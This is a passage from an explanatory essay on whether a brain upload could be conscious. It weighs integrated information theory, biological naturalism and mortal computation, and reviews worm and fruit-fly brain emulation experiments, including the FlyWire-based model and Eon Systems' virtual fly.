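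The theory's supporters had already accepted that unfolding was possible. *From the Phenomenology to the Mechanisms of Consciousness* (Oizumi, Albantakis and Tononi, 2014) stated that unconscious feed-forward systems can do the same things as conscious ones, and Tononi and Koch call an unfolded human a "perfect" zombie. Supporters respond that the theory should be tested first on people, who are certainly conscious, and then extended to harder cases. For instance, they predict that silent neurons contribute to experience as long as they could fire, but stop contributing if a drug disables them, even though they are equally quiet in both cases. Volunteers' reports could count against that prediction.

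This answer is fair for brains, but it doesn't carry over to an upload. Brains have loops, probably because feedback lets fewer cells do more, so in people integration and truthful reports may well go together. Barrett and colleagues distinguish a weak version of the theory, in which integrated information helps explain consciousness in particular experiments, from a strong version, in which consciousness is integrated information wherever it occurs. The clinical results fit both versions. Only the strong version implies anything about whether a server could be conscious, and the upload's own reports can't test it.

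*Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness*, by Kanai and Ma, offers another reply, based on what happens when someone interferes with the circuits. In the looped circuit, a single component holds a given value throughout, and clamping that component changes everything that follows. The unfolded circuit has a separate component for each tick, so an experimenter would have to clamp them all to get the same effect. An engineer can therefore measure differences between the two circuits without relying on reports. Kanai and Ma leave open whether these differences matter for consciousness. Functionalists who care about a system's inner workings need an answer too, because *A Disproof of Large Language Model Consciousness* poses a similar challenge to them.

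### Grids that do nothing

In *Why I Am Not An Integrated Information Theorist (or, The Unconscious Expander)*, published in 2014, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson objected that the theory leads to absurd conclusions about what is conscious. The best-known example is a flat grid of logic gates, each connected to its nearest neighbours. Barrett and colleagues explain that the grid's Φ grows without limit as the number of gates increases, even if every gate is off. If Φ is the amount of consciousness, a large enough grid would be more conscious than any human, even while doing nothing.

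In a reply titled *Why Scott should stare at a blank wall and reconsider*, Tononi accepted that the grid would be conscious. Supporters of the theory think that grid-like networks in the brain give us our sense of space, and that a bare grid would therefore experience something like an empty visual field.

Barrett and colleagues make this easier to accept by separating three things: the average Φ over time, how much the structure of causes and effects changes, and how complex that structure is. The idle grid has a high average Φ, but its structure doesn't change and has close to the minimum complexity. It would have one experience of empty space when someone assembled it, with no sense of time passing, and no further experience while it stayed idle. They admit that this is still odd, though less so than a grid with an unlimited amount of consciousness.

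Their defence changes the theory, however, because Albantakis and colleagues equate Φ with the quantity of consciousness. It also still implies that the grid has some experience and the server almost none. Both conclusions follow from judging a system by its wiring and ignoring what it does, so anyone who rejects the theory because of the grid can't also use it to argue that the upload wouldn't be conscious.

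### Which units, and how many grains

In June 2026 Kanai and Ma identified two assumptions behind the argument against conscious uploads. The first is that a computer's units are its hardware elements. The theory is supposed to describe a system from its own point of view, but an engineer chose to divide the machine into gates and transistors. The system's own units might instead be combinations of hardware variables, such as a weighted mixture of many voltages, and the theory could in principle apply to those.

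The second assumption is the exclusion rule, under which a system can be conscious at only one grain. If that grain is the transistors, the simulated neurons can't be conscious. Without the rule, a simulation with the right organisation might have experience at the level of its neurons, whatever was happening among the transistors. Kanai and Ma claim only that the conclusion about simulations depends on the rule, not that the rule is false.

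Exclusion is therefore an awkward principle to depend on. Barrett and colleagues find it reasonable, but consider it the only one of the theory's starting points that isn't obvious from introspection. Exclusion also makes a system's consciousness depend on its surroundings. If someone connected the patient's brain to a larger network that scored higher, her separate experience would end even if her neurons behaved exactly as before. The philosopher Hedda Hassel Mørch argued in 2019 that this dependence contradicts the claim that experience is intrinsic. Barrett and colleagues reply that "intrinsic" only has to mean independent of any observer's point of view.

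Dropping exclusion might not be enough for the upload to count as conscious. When Marshall and colleagues analysed the small computer using larger units, they required each unit to be an integrated whole itself, since they don't think a system can have integrated causal power if its units have none. The memory cells and circuits that together simulate one neuron may well fail this test. Kanai and Ma would need to find other units that pass it, or explain why units don't have to.

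Nobody has yet calculated Φ for a real brain or a real computer. Findlay and colleagues' result for their computer comes from an analysis that treated its smallest units as indivisible. A real gate consists of transistors, which consist of atoms, and the theory requires a search through every such level. According to Barrett and colleagues, no one has investigated how to carry out this search. The formulas also assume that a system's present state alone fixes the probabilities of its next one. In many descriptions of real systems, including the usual models of the brain, earlier states also matter, and the formulas then give no definite answer.

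## What living neurons do that computers do not

According to integrated information theory, running a program isn't enough for consciousness, but a machine with the right circuits could be conscious whatever it was made of. Biological naturalists agree that a program isn't enough, but they think the missing element has to do with being alive. If they are right, moving an upload to a machine with better circuits wouldn't make it conscious unless that machine were also in some sense alive.

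Searle gave the view its name. He had argued that the man in the Chinese room understands nothing, so he had to explain what a Chinese speaker has that the room lacks. He answered that brains have causal powers that produce minds, as leaves have the power to make sugar. He allowed that Martians might have minds without neurons if whatever was in their heads had equivalent powers. But he never listed the powers, so nobody could check whether a given machine had them.

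The neuroscientist Anil Seth, in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* (2025), proposes some differences between living neurons and computers that may matter for consciousness. He uses "biological naturalism" for the claim that only living systems are conscious, though perhaps not all of them. A bacterium, for example, may feel nothing. His claim does not require carbon, since he thinks living systems might exist in other chemistries.

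### Prediction in the service of staying alive

Seth starts from predictive processing, a family of theories in which the brain perceives by guessing. The signals from the patient's eyes are ambiguous, so her brain guesses that a nurse is standing in the doorway. It predicts the signals it should then receive and compares this prediction with the signals that arrive. It revises the guess until the errors are small, and the final guess is what she sees.

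Her brain treats signals from her heart, gut and blood vessels in the same way, but mainly to control her body, so a prediction can serve as a target. If her brain predicts a certain blood pressure and the signals differ, it can remove the error by changing the pressure. Seth thinks this difference in purpose affects experience. Vision presents objects laid out in space, which suits finding out what is there, while emotions feel good or bad, which suits keeping a body alive. He suggests that underneath both there may be a shapeless feeling of simply being alive.

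A functionalist can accept all of this. An accurate emulation would make the same predictions, and with an artificial body attached it would have something to regulate. Seth disagrees with the functionalist when he extends the idea of regulation to individual cells. The patient's brain keeps her body going, but each neuron also keeps itself going by continually rebuilding its own components and membrane. Biologists call this self-production autopoiesis, and Bekkers and Ciaunica also require it. Seth argues that what a cell is cannot be separated from what it does.

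To connect the cell with the perceiving brain, he uses the free energy principle, which the neuroscientist Karl Friston developed. A living thing has to stay within the narrow range of conditions in which it can survive, so it must avoid signals that would be very surprising for a creature of its kind. It can't measure the surprise directly. It can, however, measure a quantity called variational free energy, F:

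F = −log p(s) + D, where D ≥ 0

Here s is the incoming signals and p(s) is their probability under the organism's model of the world. The first term is the surprise. D measures how far the organism's current guess about the causes of the signals falls short of the best guess its model allows. Since D is never negative, F is never less than the surprise. An organism can reduce F by improving its guess, which is perception, or by acting so that less surprising signals arrive. Under some simplifying assumptions, reducing F amounts to reducing prediction error. Seth argues that metabolism, which involves free energy in the physicist's sense, is fundamentally the same process, so that a single continuous activity connects the chemistry of the cell to conscious perception.

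That last step is the most ambitious in his argument and probably the weakest. Nothing in the equation refers to cells, and programmers write software that minimises F. Seth acknowledges that people still dispute how the two kinds of free energy are related. *Steam-engine naturalism*, a commentary on his paper, objects to using these ideas to refute artificial consciousness.

Seth's argument also supports two conclusions, one much stronger than the other. The weaker one is that we can understand human consciousness only by remembering that humans are living organisms. This is compatible with a conscious upload, which would inherit the patient's way of experiencing the world through a vulnerable body. Seth leans towards the stronger conclusion, that experience depends on living material itself, but he says that his case "may well be wrong in the details, or wrong altogether".

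### What a more detailed simulation would capture

The company could respond to the biologists by simulating more of the brain. How much this would help depends on which neural activity the biologists have in mind and why they think it matters.

Firing affects a neuron's metabolism, because the cell has to spend energy pumping ions back across its membrane. According to work by Chintaluri and Vogels (2023) that Seth cites, neurons send some of their spikes, the brief electrical pulses that carry signals, to prevent a build-up of damaging oxygen compounds. A spike that looks like part of a message may therefore help maintain the cell. An emulation that left this out would get the spikes wrong, but programmers could fix that by adding a variable for the compounds in each cell. They could not program in the danger, because the simulated compounds would not damage the server.

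Seth and others think the danger matters because a living system has something to lose. The company could give the upload something to lose too, by putting it in a robot that had to find electricity and avoid damage. Seth grants that such a robot would really regulate itself, but it still wouldn't produce its own parts. That difference doesn't seem decisive, because his account of prediction and control gives some reason to expect feelings in a system that looks after itself, but much less reason to think the system must also produce its own parts.

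The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith connects mind and metabolism through physical scale. Heat keeps the large molecules inside a cell in constant random motion, and the cell works by biasing that motion, whereas a machine moves each part on command. According to Seth, Godfrey-Smith argued in 2016 that replacing living neurons with silicon ones would inevitably change both the brain's internal workings and the person's behaviour. If so, the person halfway through Chalmers's replacement would behave differently, and the puzzle of how experience could fade while behaviour stayed the same would not arise. This is close to Cao's doubt about whether anything other than a neuron could do a neuron's job. The company could test Godfrey-Smith's claim, because it implies that the emulation would be visibly wrong.

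Chemical signalling is hard to simulate mostly because of the amount of computation required. Besides signalling across individual synapses, neurons release substances such as dopamine and noradrenaline that act over large areas of the brain. These might affect the whole tone of an experience without carrying any particular message. A program could divide the brain into small cubes and track the concentration of each chemical in every cube. With cubes a thousandth of a millimetre wide, a 1.3-litre brain would require about 1.3 × 10¹⁵ concentration values for each chemical. A computer could, in principle, do this calculation.

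A neuron can fire at any moment, and its voltage can take any value in a range, but a digital computer has to round both the time and the voltage. In a chaotic system, small errors grow exponentially. If errors doubled every tenth of a second, an error of one part in 10¹⁵ would grow as large as the quantity itself after about fifty doublings, or five seconds. If the brain is chaotic in this way, no digital emulation will follow the course the patient's own brain would have taken.

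This probably doesn't matter much to the patient. A stray molecule would also have changed what her brain did next, and she would have been just as conscious. Klatzmann and Doerig (2026), in *What biology can, and cannot, tell us about conscious AI*, compare the brain to the weather. Forecasts soon go wrong in detail, but climate models still reproduce how hurricanes form, how large they grow and how fast they move. Similarly, an emulation might depart from what the patient would have thought next but still be a good model of how she thinks. Anyone who believes that consciousness needs the exact continuous process would have to explain why.

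Active neurons generate electromagnetic fields that can influence neighbouring neurons. The biochemist Nick Lane thinks the important fields come from the membranes of mitochondria, the structures that supply cells with usable energy, and that anaesthetics work by disrupting them. A program can calculate the fields and their effect on firing, but on some theories the field itself is the physical basis of experience. Even a very detailed simulation would only describe the patient's field, because the shape of the server's physical field would still depend on its own circuits.

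A simulation can in principle reproduce, at least approximately, any effect a biological property has on how neurons behave. But if consciousness depends on the property itself, and not just on its effects, no amount of detail will make the simulation conscious.

### Energy, and computation that dies with its machine

A human brain runs on about 20 watts. The philosopher Paul Thagard argued in 2022 that energy requirements undermine substrate independence, and with it the idea that minds could be transferred into computers. He reasoned that real information processing always uses energy, and that the amount depends on the material. Describing a mind only as an abstract organisation leaves out the energy that every actual mind needs.

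This is a good reason to think that some materials could never run a mind at a useful speed, but it is weak evidence about whether an emulation would have experiences. If the company could afford a power station to run the patient's emulation, the high energy use alone would not show that she felt nothing.

In 2022, the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton distinguished between immortal and mortal computation. In immortal computation, software is separate from hardware, so a program gives the same result on any machine and outlives each of them. Engineers normally build computers this way, but it uses a lot of energy because the hardware has to keep every 1 a 1 and every 0 a 0. In mortal computation, a machine learns to use the physical quirks of its own components. This would take less energy, but what the machine learned would be useful only on that machine and would be lost when it broke.

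In an early example, the researcher Adrian Thompson used simulated evolution to configure reprogrammable chips. According to Seth, some of the successful configurations relied on where components lay relative to the chip's power supply. Others worked only at the temperature of the room, so Thompson tried evolving them in fridges set to different temperatures. A diagram of the logic gates would not have explained why these chips worked, and the same configuration might not have worked on a different chip.

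Seth argues that brains are too efficient to be doing immortal computation, so if they compute at all, their computations are probably mortal. That seems plausible, but it doesn't follow that a digital computer can't reproduce what a mortal one does. An engineer could measure one of Thompson's chips and simulate it, including its quirks. Seth answers that the simulation would perform a different computation and might not be exact. A functionalist would ask why the difference matters if the simulated neurons still affect one another as the real ones did.

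In May 2026, the philosopher Wang Huaping used the idea to argue against uploading. In *Mind Uploading from the Perspective of Mortal Computation*, Wang (2026) takes three features of mortal computation from a 2023 paper by Alexander Ororbia and Friston and argues that consciousness has all three.

- **Dissipation.** The system has to take in energy and give off waste to keep going. The brain's energy use drops sharply in deep anaesthesia and coma.
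- **Idiosyncrasy.** Its working settings come from its own materials and history, so they suit no other system. An experience likewise always belongs to one particular subject.
- **Degradation.** It wears out irreversibly. Consciousness dims in degenerative disease and ends at death.

Wang then poses a dilemma that would make uploading, in the terms used here, either impossible or mistaken. If the upload runs as immortal computation, it is not conscious, and there is no point in its continuing. If it does have the three features, its consciousness is tied to its own hardware and history, and so belongs to the upload and not to the person who was uploaded.

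Wang thinks gradual replacement only hides the break in identity. Each chip removes a little of the particular structure that kept the patient conscious, until the structure supports somebody else. One objection is that brains replace their own molecules all the time, so by this reasoning ordinary life would kill us too. Wang replies that a living brain repairs itself and so preserves its individuality, whereas engineers would rebuild it from outside.

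The dilemma depends heavily on idiosyncrasy. The company's server also takes in electricity, gives off heat and eventually breaks down, so in a plain sense it already has the other two features. A functionalist would also expect energy use to drop under anaesthesia, since neurons that signal less need less energy. The remaining claim is that an experience belongs to a subject as a mortal computation belongs to its machine, but these two kinds of belonging are not obviously the same. The patient's pain would be hers alone even if she were a pattern that different machines could carry.

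Hinton's own proposal also includes a way to transfer what one mortal machine has learned to another with different quirks. The second machine trains on the first one's responses until its own match. The device in Chalmers's gradual procedure does much the same when it learns to imitate a neuron before replacing it. Wang can say that this transfers abilities and not the subject who had them, but then he needs a theory of personal identity as well as a theory of computation.

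### No restoring from a backup

Belrose's argument from irreversibility also depends on the difference between an organism and a program that anyone can copy and rerun. Belrose doesn't think greater intelligence, or even the ability to rewrite itself, would make such a program conscious.

An emulation could reproduce the learning and forgetting. The company could also delete each earlier state and run the upload only once, on a machine that cannot be paused. Belrose would presumably still object that somebody could have copied it. But uploading by scan assumes that the patient's brain can be copied too. Inventing a good enough scanner would make the patient copyable, and it is hard to believe that this would stop her back from hurting.

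Belrose also argues that history can matter even between things that look identical. Organisms grow and organise themselves, while people impose designs on computers from outside. Similarly, a perfect copy of a banknote is still a forgery because it didn't come from the mint. But a banknote's origin matters because people agree to treat notes from the mint as money, and pain doesn't seem to depend on an agreement. Most people would expect an atom-by-atom copy of a person with back pain to feel the ache too.

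### A different kind of computing

Some biologically minded researchers accept that brains compute but redefine computation. Borjan Milinkovic and Jaan Aru call their position biological computationalism and summarise it in Research in Estonia's *A new theory of biological computation might explain consciousness* (2026). They argue that the brain's way of computing has three properties that no ordinary computer combines.

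Brain computation is hybrid, because discrete events such as spikes shape continuous voltages and chemical gradients, which in turn shape the next spikes. It is also inseparable across scales. Ion channels, branches of neurons, circuits and the whole brain all affect one another, so nobody can separate the brain's algorithm from its machinery, whereas a programmer can ignore a computer's transistors. Finally, it is metabolically grounded, meaning that the need to save energy determines what the brain can represent and how it learns. Milinkovic and Aru sum up these properties as "the algorithm is the substrate", and they think the entanglement between scales is itself a way of saving energy.

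They don't claim that consciousness requires carbon. If it depends on this kind of computing, an artificial system could have it, but engineers would need to build new physical machines, not just write better programs. In that case, the patient's emulation would not be conscious on the company's server, however many ion channels the program included. A machine whose own physics had the three properties might be a candidate.

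Milinkovic and Aru may have described correctly how brains compute, but they would still have to show that consciousness requires computing of that kind. SelfAwarePatterns' *Biological computation and the nature of software* (2025) repeats a question, which it credits to the neuroscientist Hakwan Lau, about why consciousness should require it when other things the body does, such as controlling movement, do not. The brain presumably uses the same hybrid, entangled and economical computing to move an arm, yet a robot with an ordinary processor can also move one.

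### The role and the meat

Block, whose China brain was an early argument against functionalism, distinguishes a role from its realiser in *Can Only Meat Machines Be Conscious?* (2026). A role is a pattern of causes and effects, such as addition, and its realiser is whatever carries it out, such as gears, relays, transistors or nerve cells. According to SelfAwarePatterns' *Does consciousness require biology?* (2025), Block thinks functionalists have neglected the possibility that experience depends on the "subcomputational" biological processes that fill the role in us. His view does not depend on brains being hard to imitate.

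Despite the title, Block doesn't insist on meat as a material. He told the physicist Sean Carroll on the *Mindscape* podcast that his "fellow traveler" Seth cares about the material, whereas he cares about the mechanism. Neurons work by moving ions such as calcium, potassium and chloride. Block would accept different ions, or even something based on silicon, if they could work by a similar mechanism. In Carroll's example, it may matter whether a sum runs on an abacus or an electronic calculator, but not whether the abacus is wood or iron.

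A more detailed emulation would not satisfy him. If the programmers added the movement of every ion, a process that used to underlie the computation would become part of it, but transistors would still be carrying it out. In Block's version of the contrast between storms and sums, a computer can work through the steps of freezing without anything in it freezing, but a machine that does the computations involved in reasoning arguably does reason. He doesn't know whether consciousness is more like freezing or reasoning. He calls a biological requirement "equally plausible" and says he doesn't have really strong evidence for it.

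### Present in brains, but perhaps not needed

Everything that biological naturalists point to does occur in brains, but that doesn't show that consciousness needs any of it. Klatzmann and Doerig give the example of adding whole numbers, which a brain does using all sorts of biology and a calculator does without any. They also respond to the observation that every conscious being we know of is alive, pointing out that every one of them also lives on Earth, yet nobody concludes that consciousness is possible only here. Seth uses the observation more cautiously, to suggest that his view is no more speculative than computational functionalism, and that much seems fair.

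Other critics question whether the properties belong only to living things. In *Defining Biological Naturalism*, Kleiner argues that most of the properties Seth discusses might not. Analogue circuits vary continuously, for example, and every working circuit has an electromagnetic field. *Diverse Intelligence*, another reply to Seth, cites hybrids of evolved and engineered material as a reason to doubt that anyone can set convincing limits on what consciousness could be made from. In *In Search of A Biological Crux for AI Consciousness*, Saad objects that most proposed links between biology and consciousness would not settle whether a machine could be conscious. Showing that human feelings are deeply bodily is not nearly enough. Saad suggests that the question would be settled if the laws of nature allowed experience only in things with biological states.

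Klatzmann and Doerig divide biological naturalism into two versions, based on the role they give biology. In the first, living matter lets the brain process information in ways that nothing else can. In the second, a machine could process information exactly as the brain does and still not be conscious, simply because it isn't biological. They consider only the first version testable because, under the second, a person with a perfect artificial replacement for part of the brain would say and do the same things as before. Doerig gave the same reason in the unfolding argument.

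Klatzmann and Doerig also cite a real case, in which a blind patient with electrodes implanted in the visual cortex reported seeing simple shapes of light when the electrodes were active. They say that someone who holds the untestable version would have to doubt such reports forever. That goes too far for this patient, because the electrodes were stimulating living neurons, and a biological naturalist can attribute the experience to those neurons. The difficulty would become serious only if a device took over the neurons' function.

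If no experiment could show that a perfect artificial replacement had removed someone's experience, as Klatzmann and Doerig argue, then no experiment of that kind could show that it had preserved it either. Scientists may have reason to work on something else if the biological claim is untestable, but Klatzmann and Doerig accept that it could be true. The patient can't set the claim aside so easily, because she is worried that it might be true.

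The testable version is compatible with computational functionalism, because consciousness might consist in a kind of information processing that only living things can carry out. *From cacophony to hierarchy* similarly treats theories that require a particular material as limits on what could perform a function. If this is right, the patient's upload will fail because the company can't build it properly, not because a properly built one would lack consciousness.

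### Whether life on Earth is special

*The Copernican Argument for Alien Consciousness*, by Schwitzgebel and the philosopher Jeremy Pober, develops the comparison between being the only conscious species and living at the centre of the universe. It concerns behaviourally sophisticated species, which pursue complicated goals, communicate and cooperate. If only one galaxy in a billion has ever produced such a species, the trillion or so galaxies in the observable universe have produced about a thousand.

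Evolution elsewhere would probably not have produced our particular ion channels or neurotransmitters, so the argument counts against anyone who thinks that experience requires the details of Earth biology. It may count against Block's view, depending on how specific a mechanism that view requires. The title of his forthcoming reply to Seth, *A Speculative Argument against Consciousness in AI (and Perhaps Some Invertebrates)*, indicates that he is prepared to deny consciousness to some animals on this planet.

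This argument has little force against Seth. The aliens in the example evolved, so they presumably take in energy, repair themselves and can die. A thousand conscious species, all alive and no two with the same chemistry, would fit both his view and biological computationalism.

The comparison with astronomy is also inexact. People could have discovered whether they lived at the centre of the universe, but nobody could discover that they had no experiences. Only conscious beings can wonder at their luck in being conscious, however rare consciousness may be, so there is less of a coincidence to explain.

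Schwitzgebel and Pober don't extend their argument to mimics. An accurate emulation copies the inner workings that produced the patient's behaviour as well as the behaviour itself, so it is not quite a mimic. But because it isn't an independently evolved species either, the argument gives the patient no direct reason to trust it.

### Observations that would help

Klatzmann and Doerig say a biological theory would have to name a feature, predict that people are conscious when it is present and not when it is absent, and show that no machine could do what it does. They think researchers have so far met at most one of the last two requirements for any one feature. Experiments have linked consciousness to the way some neurons combine signals arriving at different branches, but nobody has shown that an artificial system couldn't do the same. Other researchers have described features that would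 be very hard to build, but haven't shown that consciousness depends on them.

Lane's proposal about anaesthetics is hard to test. Even if every anaesthetic turned out to disrupt mitochondria, a functionalist would answer that neurons short of energy signal differently, and that this change in signalling removes consciousness. To support Lane, an experimenter would have to alter the fields without altering the signalling, but a volunteer whose signalling stayed the same would report no change.

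The claim that the brain's levels are inseparable is easier to test, because it implies that no coarse description of a brain is causally closed. Let M be such a description, for instance which neurons are firing, and m a complete one that includes the chemistry. M is closed if

I(Mₜ₊₁ ; mₜ | Mₜ) = 0

The condition is that the chemistry adds nothing to a prediction of the next firing pattern. Properly working computers meet the equivalent condition by design, and Seth notes that researchers have begun to develop measures of this kind for complex systems. If the chemistry improved the prediction very little in a waking brain, the company could leave it out, which would seriously weaken Milinkovic and Aru's case. If the improvement stayed large at every level of detail tested, they would be right about how brains work. To connect this with experience, they would want the improvement to change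 with consciousness, for instance by falling in dreamless sleep and rising again in dreams.

Artificial brain parts would also provide evidence. If devices that copied all the known signals of a patch of cortex kept failing, and patients said that part of their experience had gone, the neurons must have been doing something the engineers had missed. A long run of successes would make it less likely that living tissue has abilities nothing else can match. Neither result would test the view that the living material matters for its own sake. Emulating a small animal is a way to look for abilities unique to living tissue without surgery on a person. If a model with only neurons and connections behaves as the animal does, the chemistry it leaves out was not needed for that behaviour.

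## What brain emulation experiments have achieved and what they can show

To build the patient's upload, the company would have to complete steps that researchers have only partly carried out, and mostly on small animals.

1. **Preserve.** Chemicals fix the brain tissue so that it keeps its structure after death.
2. **Image.** A machine cuts the tissue into slices a few tens of nanometres (millionths of a millimetre) thick, and an electron microscope photographs each one.
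3. **Trace.** Software follows every neuron from slice to slice and marks the synapses, and people correct its mistakes. The result is a wiring diagram, or connectome.
4. **Infer.** Researchers work out how strongly each connection excites or inhibits the next neuron, and how each neuron responds to its inputs.
5. **Simulate.** They run the model, connect it to a real or virtual body, and compare it with the animal.

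The fourth step is the hardest to do from a dead brain. Electron microscopes show shapes well but reveal little about the receptors and ion channels that determine what a synapse does. In small animals, researchers can get the missing information by recording from living neurons or by switching them on and off with light, a technique called optogenetics.

Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, a roadmap that grew out of an Oxford workshop, distinguish an emulation from a simulation. They describe a system by its state x, a rule f that updates the state, and a rule g that turns the state into output:

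x(t+1) = f(input, x(t)), output(t) = g(x(t))

A simulation only has to give nearly the same outputs as the original system for the same inputs. An emulation must also update its internal states by the same function f, apart from a relabelling of those states. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difference with a language model trained on someone's diary. If a friend asks about a childhood event that the diary leaves out, the model will probably make something up. An emulation of the person would either remember the event or report that it didn't.

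### How much detail is enough

An emulation has to match the brain's internal workings at some level of detail. The roadmap lists eleven candidate levels, some of which are grouped here.

| Level | What the model represents |
|---|---|
| 1–2 | Mental functions, or whole brain regions and their connections |
| 3 | Average activity of neurons or groups of neurons |
| 4 | Individual neurons that fire, and their synapses |
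| 5 | Also ion channels, voltages and ion concentrations |
| 6 | Also concentrations of neurotransmitters and products of metabolism |
| 7 | Also proteins and gene expression |
| 8–9 | Also the states of protein complexes and their places in the cell |
| 10 | Single molecules |
| 11 | Quantum interactions |

Going down the table, programmers need less understanding of how the brain works but far more data and computing power.

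Sandberg and Bostrom assume that the brain is causally closed at some level between single atoms and the brain as a whole, so that a model at that level can leave out everything finer. They call this scale separation. A turbulent fluid doesn't have it, because small eddies keep changing the large ones. Nobody knows whether the brain has such a level or, if it does, where it lies. Experimenters have swayed an animal's sensory decision by stimulating a single neuron, so small disturbances can sometimes have large effects.

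In an informal poll at the 2007 workshop, most of the experts favoured levels 4 to 6. Two thought a coarser model might be enough, and two thought that elements of levels 8 and 9 might be necessary, at least at first. Zanichelli and colleagues still list the question as unresolved, and they think only a cycle of modelling and experiment can answer it.

### A worm with a known wiring diagram

The roundworm *C. elegans* has roughly 300 neurons. In 1986, after some fifteen years of work, John White and colleagues published a map of its wiring, including about 5,000 chemical synapses. They had pieced the map together from several worms. Later studies found that 40 to 50% of the synaptic connections can differ between worms of the same age and sex.

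The OpenWorm project began in 2011 and produced a virtual worm that can crawl but can't learn or find its way to food. Its builders had electrical measurements for only a few of the worm's ion channels and had to borrow values from other species. Signals in the model also ran only from the nervous system to the body, so the nervous system got no feedback from the worm's movements.

BAAIWorm, a 2024 model of the worm C. elegans, simulates the feedback loop between brain, body and environment. It models 136 neurons in fine detail, along with 96 muscles, and the simulated worm zigzags towards a chemical source much as real worms do. But only five of the neuron models had been checked against recordings from single cells. The synapses were also tuned until the network's activity resembled recordings from real worms, so that resemblance is weaker evidence than if the wiring alone had produced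 it.

A 2023 experiment by Randi and colleagues helps explain why the wiring wasn't enough. They activated neurons in the worm's head with light while recording from the others, and measured how signals travelled between 23,433 pairs of neurons. The signals often differed from what one would expect from the wiring diagram. One reason is that neurons also release small proteins called neuropeptides, which reach other cells without passing through a synapse. Zanichelli and colleagues found no simulation of the worm that included neuropeptides.

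### A fly brain with one adjustable number

The fruit fly has a much larger brain, but researchers have had more success in predicting what parts of it do. In 2024 the FlyWire project published the wiring of an adult female's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons and 50 million synapses. People had spent 33 person-years correcting the software's tracing of the neurons.

Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, turned this map into a running model of 127,400 neurons at roughly level 4. Every neuron follows the same equation:

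dv/dt = (g − (v − v_rest)) / T

Here v is the neuron's voltage, g is its input, and T is 20 milliseconds. With no input, the voltage drifts back to its resting value of −52 millivolts. If it reaches −45 millivolts, the neuron fires and resets. When a neuron fires, each of its synapses onto another neuron adds 0.275 millivolts to that neuron's g, or subtracts 0.275 if the firing neuron is inhibitory. This change fades within a few milliseconds. By these equations, about 160 excitatory synapses would have to act at once to make a resting neuron fire.

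The model has only one free parameter, which Shiu and colleagues set to 0.275 using what was already known about feeding. They took the other values from earlier studies. Software had predicted from the microscope images whether each neuron was excitatory or inhibitory.

The researchers tested the model mainly on feeding. When a hungry fly tastes sugar, it extends its proboscis, or feeding tube, and a motor neuron called MN9 lifts the tube's largest segment. When the researchers activated the model's sugar-sensing neurons, MN9 fired in every run. When they shuffled the strengths of the connections, MN9 fired in only 1 run out of 100, so the result depended on the fly's actual wiring.

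They then activated 106 types of neuron, one type at a time, both in the model and in live flies.

| | Proboscis moved in live flies | Proboscis did not move |
|---|---|---|
| Model's MN9 fired | 10 | 1 |
| Model's MN9 stayed silent | 4 | 91 |

The model was right for 101 of the 106 types, or 95%, but guessing "no movement" every time would have scored 87%. A more informative result is that the model identified 10 of the 14 types that do move the proboscis, with only one false alarm. Its accuracy was 91% across all 164 predictions that the researchers could check, and 84% with this screen excluded.

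The best evidence is an unexpected result about a group of taste neurons labelled Ir94e. Earlier work had suggested that these neurons attract flies to low concentrations of salt, but in the model, activating them suppressed feeding unless the sugar signal was strong. The researchers activated the neurons in live flies and found the same pattern. The model also identified the main neurons of a second circuit, which makes a fly clean its antennae.

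The model's errors are also informative. In the model, no neuron fires until something activates it, so inhibitory neurons often have nothing to inhibit. This probably explains why it wrongly predicted that an inhibitory type called Phantom would have no effect on feeding. It also failed to predict that a type called Usnea matters for feeding. When the researchers disabled a gene that flies need to process neuropeptides only in Usnea neurons, feeding suffered just as it did when they silenced those neurons altogether. Usnea therefore seems to rely on neuropeptide signalling, which also complicates efforts to model the worm.

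Both circuits are short paths from a sense organ to a movement, and the researchers chose them partly because earlier experiments had described them well. Even the strongest sugar signal made only 455 of the model's neurons fire. The model does not simulate hunger or learning.

### What moved the virtual fly

In March 2026 Eon Systems, a company where Shiu now works, released a video of a virtual fly that walks towards food, stops to clean dust off its antennae, walks on and eats. In an announcement reproduced in Human Progress' *the first multi behavior brain upload*, the company's co-founder called this a brain upload and described the fly's behaviours as "driven by the emulated brain's own circuit dynamics". The co-founder also gave the brain model's accuracy as 95%, which matches the result of the 106-type screen but not the overall figure of 91%.

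Eon Systems' own technical account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), is more careful and describes the work as an integration of existing models. The brain is Shiu and colleagues' model. The body is NeuroMechFly, software from the Swiss university EPFL that simulates a fly's joints and the forces on them. Its second version added virtual eyes and antennae, as EPFL's *Simulating how fruit flies see, smell, and navigate* explains. Every 15 milliseconds, Eon's program passes sensory signals from the body to the brain model and commands back.

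| Behaviour | What the brain model supplied | What the body software and programmers supplied |
|---|---|---|
| Walking | Activity in one type of neuron, which sets the speed | The leg movements, from controllers that had learned to imitate real flies |
| Turning | Activity in two types of neuron linked to steering | The way that activity changes the fly's path |
| Grooming | A path from the antennae's touch sensors to neurons that trigger grooming | The virtual dust and the movements of the forelegs |
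| Feeding | A path from the taste sensors to MN9 | The food and the conversion of MN9's activity into movement |

The brain model therefore influences when the simulated fly turns, grooms or eats, but doesn't compute the leg movements. Eon Systems compares its method to predicting a car's path from the steering wheel and pedals without simulating the engine. More than a thousand neurons carry commands down from a real fly's brain. Eon uses only a handful, and its team chose by hand how strongly each one affects the body. A separate published model of the fly's visual system also feeds signals into the brain model, but Eon calls them "decorative" because they hardly affect what the simulated fly does.

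Another team built a virtual fly that walks and flies realistically under the control of an artificial neural network, which learned by imitating recordings of real flies. In Janelia's *Artificial intelligence brings a virtual fly to life*, the lead researcher says the network "is like a little brain." The team did not copy its wiring from a fly, however, so a lifelike gait is poor evidence that a brain model is accurate.

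Eon's fly is also not a copy of a particular fly in the sense that would matter to the patient. Sandberg and Bostrom reserve "individual brain emulation" for a model whose activity resembles that of the original brain more than that of any other brain. Checking this would require recordings of brain activity from the same fly whose brain was imaged, and datasets that combine recordings and images from one animal are extremely rare.

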